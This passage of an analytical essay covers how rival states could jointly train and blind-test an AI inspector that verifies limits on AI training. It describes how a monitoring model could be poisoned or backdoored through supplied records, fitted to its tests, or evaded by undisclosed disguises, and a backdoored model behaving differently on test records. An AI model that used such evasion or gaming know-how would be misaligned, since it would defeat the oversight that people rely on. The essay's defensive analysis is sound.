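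Under one proposal, inspectors would choose the reference at random from warheads on deployed missiles. A state is unlikely to put many dummies on missiles it relies on for defence. If a tenth of the missiles carried dummies, the inspectors would have a one in ten chance of picking a dummy. If they picked three missiles and compared the warheads, the chance that all three were dummies would be about one in a thousand, and a mixture of real warheads and dummies would expose the fraud. The inspectors would have to watch the warhead from the moment it left the missile and repeat the process for each type of weapon. Both sides would also have to guard the stored template. An attribute check on the chosen warhead would give some extra assurance.

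Kimpson compares his detector's training recordings to such a template, because in both cases the host provides the reference for what is normal. A and B could borrow the idea of choosing something that the other side really uses. B could pick at random from the AI models that A's companies sell and ask for the records of the runs that trained them. A capable model requires a large amount of training, much as a working deterrent requires real warheads. But this works only if A has kept the records, and it can't cover models that A keeps secret.

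### The Niger documents

A rival's evidence can also be forged, as the IAEA found in 2003. Before invading Iraq, the American and British governments said it had sought uranium from Africa. The claim was believable because, as Baker notes, Iraq had come close to developing nuclear weapons despite earlier inspections. In February 2003 the United States gave the IAEA copies of documents that appeared to describe a uranium sale by Niger.

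The inspectors compared the documents' form, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government. One letter, dated 2000, bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion began, ElBaradei told the United Nations Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

The inspectors exposed the forgery because they could study the documents closely and compare them with genuine ones. B could do neither if a sealed machine trained on A's records and then erased them. Iran was in a similar position over the "alleged studies" because the IAEA could not give it copies. The Niger forgers also made elementary mistakes. A state with a good simulator and years of its own measurements could produce false chip readings without such mistakes.

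The Americans who passed on the Niger documents may not have known that they were false. B could make the same mistake with stolen records. If A's security service discovered B's source, it could leave the source in place and give the source misleading measurements. B would then contribute those measurements to the inspector, believing they were its most valuable evidence.

### Safeguards for supplied examples

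Sensors could sign their readings with a secret key, so that A could not alter a record after the measurement without being detected. But a signature does not show what the chip was doing, and A could stage the activity that a working sensor records. A could also forge readings if it extracted the key, as researchers have done with the protected keys of ordinary processors. The states would therefore need to build the sensors together and fit them with seals that reveal tampering.

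Both sides can trust an example's label if they record the example together. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings themselves, under conditions that prevent the operator from secretly training a model. A and B could agree on a program, watch it run and each measure it with their own meter. A is unlikely to allow this in its weapons laboratories. It could send a few racks of the same equipment to a neutral building, but the recordings would then not reflect the effects of the laboratory's cooling and power supply.

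If A has many old records, B should choose which ones to use. Suppose A has 500 suitable weekly records and a tenth of them involve disguises. If B picks fifty at random, the chance that it gets no disguises is less than 1%, whereas A could easily pick fifty without any. Random selection works only if the list is complete. B cannot count training runs from satellites, as inspectors can count missiles, but it could check that a building which used full power all year has a record for every week, and ask about any gaps.

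A should also have to publish a commitment to each record soon after making it, before B chooses. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a similar exchange of data on shorter-range nuclear weapons. It combines American and Russian methods of making cryptographic fingerprints. In the simplest combination, each record gets one fingerprint of each type, so a state would have to defeat both to alter the data later.

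B could then open some records for a spot check. If A had forged five of its fifty records, opening ten at random would include at least one forgery 69% of the time, and opening twenty-five would do so 97% of the time. But a commitment proves only that a record hasn't changed since A committed to it, not that the record is true. To recognise a forgery, B has to compare it with something else, such as its own meter outside the building or the power company's bills. A also loses the secrecy of every record that B's engineers read. A sealed machine could make the comparison instead, provided that B can supply the outside measurements.

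These checks establish where the data came from, but not how it will affect the inspector. To measure that effect, the states could train one version of the inspector with A's records and another without them, then compare the verdicts on the same test set. If the version without A's records caught nine of ten staged violations and the version with them caught four, B would have good reason to object. A difference of one or two could easily be chance, so the states should train each version many times with different random numbers, which is practical for a small chip inspector. They should do this in a sealed machine, because the difference between the two versions could reveal A's secrets.

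The comparison would find clumsy poisoning and some false labels. It would miss a backdoor whose trigger was not in the test set. It would also miss omissions, because leaving out some of A's examples would not make the inspector worse than the version trained without any of them.

Differential privacy could limit the damage instead of detecting it. If each facility has *ε* = 0.1, then adding all five of A's facilities can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, leaving *δ* aside. An inspector that would have missed a violation 10% of the time without those facilities would miss it at most 16.5% of the time with them, whatever records A chose. The same limit means that honest records could not reduce the misses below about 6%. As with privacy, a guarantee this strong would need more noise than so few facilities can support.

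B could get a firmer guarantee if the states inspected A with both versions of the detector, one trained on everyone's records and the other on all records except A's. The states would investigate any record that either version flagged. A's data could then add alarms but never cancel one raised by the version trained without it, so A would gain nothing by planting a backdoor through its records. For inspections of B, the second version would exclude B's records instead.

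This would cause more false alarms. If each version wrongly flags 2% of permitted records, the pair could flag up to 4%, or about twenty a year across the ten facilities instead of ten. The version trained without A's data would probably wrongly flag more than 2% in A's laboratories, because its training included no examples of permitted work there. A could also fear that B had chosen its examples to cause those alarms. A should therefore be able to have that version tested on A's compliant records before the treaty takes effect, preferably in the sealed machine so that A can't practise against a copy.

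Keeping both versions would not help B detect a disguise that A never disclosed. For that, B needs its own examples, including some that A has not seen.

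## How can each side test the inspector on cases it will not disclose?

State B could stage training runs with disguises it invented, or use records its spies obtained, as test cases that it keeps from State A. A will want its own secret cases for B's facilities. Both states have to run these cases through a model they share, and a few dozen cases prove less than most governments would expect. No rival states are known to have tested a shared inspector this way, so the evidence comes from statistics, companies and institutes that test AI models, and arms-control exercises.

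### How many cases a claim needs

If an inspector misses a fraction *p* of violations, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent test cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *p*, the testers need enough cases to push this chance down to 5%:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

The same formula works for false alarms, with compliant cases in place of violations.

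| Claim, with 95% confidence | Cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 violations |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 violations |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 violations |
| False-alarm rate below 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 compliant cases |

A handy shortcut is that *n* cases without an error support a claim of roughly 3/*n*.

If the states test the inspector on all fifty of A's violation examples and it catches every one, they can claim a miss rate below 5.8%. A single miss raises that bound to 9.1%. If they train on forty examples and test on ten, a perfect score only lets them claim a miss rate below 26%.

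Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that cases are independent, but records from the same building resemble each other. If the states cautiously count each of A's five buildings as one case, a perfect score on the fifty records shows only that the miss rate is below 45%.

The claim also assumes that future violations will resemble the mixture in the test, but a cheating state has no reason to match that mixture. For example, suppose an inspector always catches four kinds of disguise and misses a fifth kind half the time. If the test contains equal numbers of each, the overall miss rate is 10%. A state that knows about the fifth kind will use only that one and have a 50% chance of escaping detection.

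Each type therefore needs its own count. For the twenty families of disguise that Rahman and Tajdari tried on AI chips, 29 cases each would come to 580. But an inspector that missed 10% of every family would still get a perfect score on about one of the twenty by luck. To be 95% confident that it misses less than 10% of every family, the testers would need 57 cases of each, or 1,140 in total. They could stage that many on single chips in a few days, but could not get that many from weapons laboratories. No number of cases would cover a type that nobody thought to include.

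Measuring the false alarm rate takes even more test cases. At the 3.06% rate that Rahman and Tajdari reported, an inspector that checked 1,000 lawful cases and one real violation would raise about 32 flags, and about 31 of them would be wrong. A test result also holds only for the threshold used in the test, since moving the threshold changes both error rates.

The states would struggle to prove a very low false-alarm rate for their sensitive facilities. Ten facilities produce 520 weekly records a year, so collecting 30,000 would take 58 years. A full year without a false alarm supports a claim that the rate is at most about 0.6%, which still allows for three false alarms in the following year. Cutting the records into 30-second windows gives far more cases, but neighbouring windows are nearly identical. Commercial data centres could supply plenty of independent records, but these are weak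 evidence of the false-alarm rate at an intelligence computing centre.

### Running a test in private

The political scientist Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives two reasons for a verifying state to hide its tests. Their contents may be dangerous or secret, and a state that knows the questions can prepare for them while breaking the rule they check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building verification into AI chips, warns that a developer who has seen a test could train its model to behave safely only on the tested tasks, or to hide its real abilities. With a shared inspector, A could similarly adjust its contribution until the inspector passes B's test but still misses other violations.

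A and B could run a private test as follows:

1. They freeze the inspector, including its threshold, and publish a commitment to it.
2. B assembles its cases, labels each one "violation" or "permitted", and publishes a commitment to the set. It mixes a long random number into the data first. Otherwise A could make fingerprints of likely records and look for a match.
3. Both states agree on a short program that runs the cases and counts the errors, and on what it may release, for example "pass" if there is no more than one miss.
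4. They load this program onto a machine that neither can read and confirm that nothing else is running.
5. Each side sends its material in encrypted form. The machine recalculates the fingerprints and stops if they differ from the published ones.
6. The machine runs the test, releases the agreed result to both states at the same moment, and erases the rest.
7. Before every later inspection, the states check that the inspector still has the fingerprint they tested.

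The commitments stop A from swapping the inspector after the test and stop B from changing its test cases after seeing the result, but they do not show that B labeled the cases honestly. B could label one of A's lawful simulations a violation, count the inspector's correct answer as a failure, and demand retraining that would make it wrongly flag A's laboratories. So somebody has to check the labels. The states could let experts from a neutral country open a random sample of the cases, or admit only staged runs that such experts had witnessed.

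A should be able to run the same kind of test with its own lawful work. It could then find out whether the inspector would falsely accuse its weapons laboratories, without showing B what those laboratories do.

### Demonstrations with real AI models

AI companies and the organisations that test their models have a similar problem. The company wants to protect its weights, and the testers want to keep their questions out of the next model's training data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a solution that OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute).

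Each organisation first published made-up data in the same format as its secret material. A researcher used this data to write the test program. Both organisations then read and approved the program and sent their real inputs over encrypted connections to a secure enclave on Microsoft's cloud. Only the researcher who had started the test received the result, and the enclave shut down. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The calculation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest preparing and approving it.

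The procedure hid the model's weights from the testers and the questions from Anthropic, but it did not hide the model's architecture or the test program. The pilot also involved no real secrets, because the model was GPT-2, an old public one, and the test was five rows from a biology data set. Harack cites the pilot as evidence that such tests could take place "at scale today". OpenMined is more cautious, acknowledging in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot did not achieve the central aim of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

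A later test, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026, came much closer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first double-blind test of a proprietary, frontier-class model, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. They had been held in reserve, and no model had ever processed them. Staff at AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, encrypted the questions, decrypted Gemini's answers and judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions.

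Both sides may also want to hide some of their code. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting each side black out parts of its program while the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. This did not fully work for Gemini because rewriting the model's software to use only openly published components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore agreed to run some code that nobody outside Google could inspect.

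Google also supplied the cloud computer, and its services signed and verified the report on what software the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues say that this increases the trust placed in Google. A commercial tester can reasonably accept that, since stealing a few safety questions would put Google's reputation at risk. For B, a similar arrangement would mean testing the inspector in A's building, on A's computer, and relying on A to certify the software. Enclaves also have known weaknesses against an attacker with physical access, which is another reason to use the jointly guarded building instead.

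The party that hosts the enclave has one special power, which is to switch it off. The host could do this to stop a test it expected the inspector to fail, so the treaty should count an interrupted test as failed until someone repeats it.

These demonstrations also differ from what A and B need in that AVERI read every answer. That is harmless when the tester wants the model to improve, but if B learned the inspector's verdict on each of its fifty cases, it would know which disguises work.

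### What the scores give away

A total score can reveal almost as much as a list of individual results if the tester may repeat the test. Suppose B runs fifty cases and learns that the inspector missed three. B then replaces one case, runs the test again and gets two misses. The inspector must have missed the old case and caught the new one. By swapping one case at a time, B can work out which of its disguises the inspector catches.

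Releasing only "pass" or "fail" slows this down only slightly. If exactly one of B's twenty disguises fools the inspector, B can put ten of them into a test that fails if any gets through. B then knows which half to search next, and five tests are enough to find the disguise. A state could do this over several years of apparently routine testing. The treaty would have to limit the number of tests and fix the mixture of cases in each, so that B cannot choose the next test based on the last result.

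Scores also leak information about the test to the people who build the inspector. They can fit the inspector to the test without seeing any of its cases, by trying many versions and keeping the one with the best score. Trask and colleagues cite a study by Singh and others, which found that one leading AI company had tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and then published the best.

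The same thing could happen here through luck alone. If 27 versions of the inspector each truly catch 80% of violations and make their mistakes independently, there is a 74% chance that at least one will catch 90% or more on a test of 50 violations. The developers would announce that version's score in good faith, but it would still miss one violation in five. They should choose a version using other data and use B's secret cases only once, at the end.

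A third kind of leak concerns lawful work. If A tests the inspector on records from a weapons laboratory and both states see many false alarms, B learns that something in that laboratory looks like AI training. A would prefer to see such a result alone, but then B would have to trust A's explanation of why the inspector needed changing.

Test cases therefore become less reliable with use. Once a case has influenced a decision about the inspector, the next score on it will be slightly too high, and once a developer has trained on it, the score may be meaningless. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and others, who found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 AI models. MLCommons keeps a reserve of unused test cases for this reason.

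A and B should retire cases after use too, but if B used ten of its fifty real records a year, it would run out in five years, and each year's perfect score would support only the 26% claim. Staged runs on a few chips cost so little that B could make 59 new ones every year. It would be sensible to use those for the statistics and save the stolen or secret records for rare tests, where even one miss would matter.

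### Who reports a blind spot?

Suppose B's test uncovers a disguise that the inspector misses. If B reports it, the developers can train the inspector to recognise it. But they will need examples, from which A can learn what B tried and how well B understands evasion. A could also use the disguise to cheat until the inspector is retrained. If B says nothing, it keeps a way to cheat. Governments that find a flaw in widely used software face a similar choice between reporting it to the maker and keeping it for spying.

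Silence can be attractive even to a state that has no plan to cheat, because the disguise is insurance in case the treaty goes badly. Let *G* be what B gains by keeping the option, *D* the harm it suffers from disclosure, *L* what it would lose if A used the same disguise, and *q* the chance that A has it or will find it. B does better by reporting only if

*qL* > *G* + *D*

If *G* is 10, *D* is 5 and *L* is 40, B should report the disguise only if it thinks A has more than a 37.5% chance of using it. Nobody could measure these quantities accurately, but the formula shows which blind spots will stay hidden. A simple trick that any engineer might think of has a high *q*, so B has a selfish reason to get it fixed. A trick that depends on equipment only B has, such as an unusual power supply, has a *q* close to zero. B would never voluntarily report that kind of trick, although it is the kind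 A most needs to know about.

Neutral testers would have no such reason to keep quiet. A third country could employ engineers to invent disguises, stage them and report every miss. They would probably find the simple tricks, but they would know much less about the equipment in weapons laboratories. Their list of unrepaired misses would also be very valuable to both states' spies, and A and B might suspect the neutral country of helping one of them.

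In a second approach, the states commit to reporting the result before anyone knows what it is. Both states deposit cases in the sealed machine, which sorts them into broad categories such as slowing the chips down, mixing training with lawful work, and imitating another activity. The machine then reports to both states which categories passed. Suppose a category contains four disguises, two from each state, and fails because the inspector missed one. Both A and B learn that the category needs work, so B cannot hide the result, but B cannot tell whether the missed disguise was one of its own.

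The categories have to be broad enough to hide individual cases but narrow enough to help with repairs. A state that had a category to itself would learn exactly how well its own disguises worked. To make repairs, the machine could train a new version on the missed cases without showing them to anyone, then remove those cases from future tests. The cases would then carry the same risks as other training data.

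B could still keep its best disguise out of the machine, but then it would not know whether the disguise worked on the real inspector. It could test the disguise on an imitation, but would have to risk exposure based on those results. This makes cheating less attractive but does not close the blind spot.

The third possibility is to reward states for disclosing the disguises that fool the inspector. Anthropic's cash prizes brought in people willing to attack its classifiers and report what they found, but those people had little use for a jailbreak afterwards. A government that has found a way around an arms treaty will not give it up for money. It might accept something it values more, such as fewer inspections of its sensitive sites for a year. The treaty should at least promise that nobody may treat a disclosed disguise as evidence of cheating. That promise should cover small staged tests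 but not large forbidden runs, or a state could cheat for years and confess just before it was caught. Rewards also create a risk that a state helping to train the inspector could plant a blind spot and then collect the reward for finding it.

Reporting results by category looks like the most promising of these remedies, because states could no longer choose to stay silent about any case already in the machine. Neutral testers could add cases to every category, which would also make it harder for either state to work out whose disguise had failed. Rewards seem more useful for simple tricks that a state is already partly willing to report.

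### Prepared chemical samples

To check that the national laboratories that analyse its samples are competent, the OPCW regularly sends them test samples of materials such as soil or water. One experienced laboratory prepares these samples and adds chemicals to them. The participants, who do not know what is in the samples, have fifteen days to find the chemicals and report them. Another laboratory helps to judge the reports.

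A laboratory loses marks if it misses a chemical, and it fails the whole test if it reports a relevant chemical that was not there. To keep its status as a designated laboratory, it needs at least two top marks and one second-best mark in its three latest tests. The OPCW has suspended laboratories that did not meet this requirement.

A few tests provide little evidence. If each contained five chemicals, three perfect results would show only that a laboratory misses fewer than 18% of chemicals. The scheme's strength is that testing never stops, so a laboratory's record grows and a decline becomes visible. A and B could copy this by testing the inspector with new cases every few months. They could also copy the division of labour, with one group preparing the cases and another marking them.

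The OPCW's problem is easier in one respect, because neither a laboratory nor the people who prepare its test samples gain if it fails to recognise a nerve agent. But the test only measures how well laboratories find the chemicals that somebody chose to add. Before the Salisbury poisoning, a laboratory could have earned perfect marks for years without receiving a sample that contained a Novichok.

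The participants also know they are being tested and may work more carefully than usual. A model can't try harder, but one with a backdoor could treat test records differently if they had a recognisable feature. A and B could guard against this by mixing staged violations into ordinary inspection records. The sealed machine would store fingerprints of the staged violations and remove any flags on them before reporting, so that nobody accused A of a violation that B had staged.

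### Field exercises with staged evidence

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force. A member could then request an inspection of the site of a suspected nuclear explosion, which would go ahead if the organisation's Executive Council approved. To practise, the CTBTO simulates a violation and sends a team to investigate. It has held three full-scale exercises, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026. A smaller exercise in Hungary in 2024 had 40 stand-in inspectors and a search area of 382 square kilometres, according to Scoop's *High-level Visit Offers Behind The Scenes Look At CTBTO Build-Up Exercise* (2024).

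The Namibian exercise began on 10 October and was due to end on 20 November. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that it involved about 250 experts, 150 tonnes of equipment and outside evaluators. The inspectors had to search about 900 square kilometres for planted sites, according to Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026). Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told the Russian journalist Elena Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that an international group wrote the scenario and placed physical evidence on the ground, without using nuclear material. One team played the inspectors, and others played the inspected country and the countries that had asked for the inspection. The experts came from more than sixty countries, including Russia.

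The people who write the exercise scenario are separate from the people it tests. In *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, Summers and Bramnik, two CTBTO staff members, describe an outside task force of experts from selected member states that writes the scenario, which then goes through peer review. The task force also prepares the data that the inspectors' instruments would have recorded after a real explosion.

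Summers and Bramnik list how fully each exercise has covered the inspectors' methods. In 2008 the inspectors did not practise measuring radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out of the ground after an underground explosion. In 2014 they practised it at least partly, using equipment borrowed from member states, and the method was fully available for 2026. Neither of the first two exercises included drilling, which was still little more than a concept when the 2026 exercise was being planned. A and B could keep a similar list of the disguises and kinds of facility that each test of the inspector had covered.

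These exercises are good for finding missing equipment and confused procedures, but they can't measure a detection rate. There have been three in eighteen years, and even perfect results in all three would be consistent with a miss rate as high as 63%. The organisers also plan to speed up, disturb or steer the inspectors' work so that the exercise meets its objectives, which is sensible for training but would spoil a blind test. *The gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025), a poster at a CTBTO conference, describes some artificiality as unavoidable and notes that the organisers can choose a convenient location.

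An older and much smaller exercise is closer to what A and B need. In October 1998, American and Russian experts met in Snezhinsk, home of a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and took turns hiding an imaginary nuclear test from each other on paper. The Russians wrote the first scenario and played the suspected country while the Americans inspected, then they swapped roles. Two evaluators from each side judged both rounds.

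In the Russian scenario, the suspected country blamed the tremor on blasting at a quarry. The Russians filled the seismic data with local noise such as heavy machinery. Over two days the American team recorded 84 detections, only one of them at more than one station. The Americans worked out that they should ignore detections from a single station, and later detections at several stations led them to the site. In the American scenario, the Russians spread thirty seismic stations over a regular grid and picked up aftershocks at once, but the stations were too far apart to locate the aftershocks well. On day 21 of the imaginary inspection, the Russians detected argon-37, a radioactive gas that an underground nuclear explosion produces.

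Both teams found the explosion, but two successes out of two are compatible with a miss rate of up to 78%. The exercise revealed more about how the two sides work. The Americans largely trusted the maps their hosts supplied and flew to the features they couldn't explain, while the Russians assumed the maps were incomplete and searched the whole area. By taking part, each side gave the other useful information about how its inspectors might search in future. Each side also chose what to hide and how to hide it, and an expert who knew a very good way to conceal a nuclear test had a strong reason to leave it out of the scenario.
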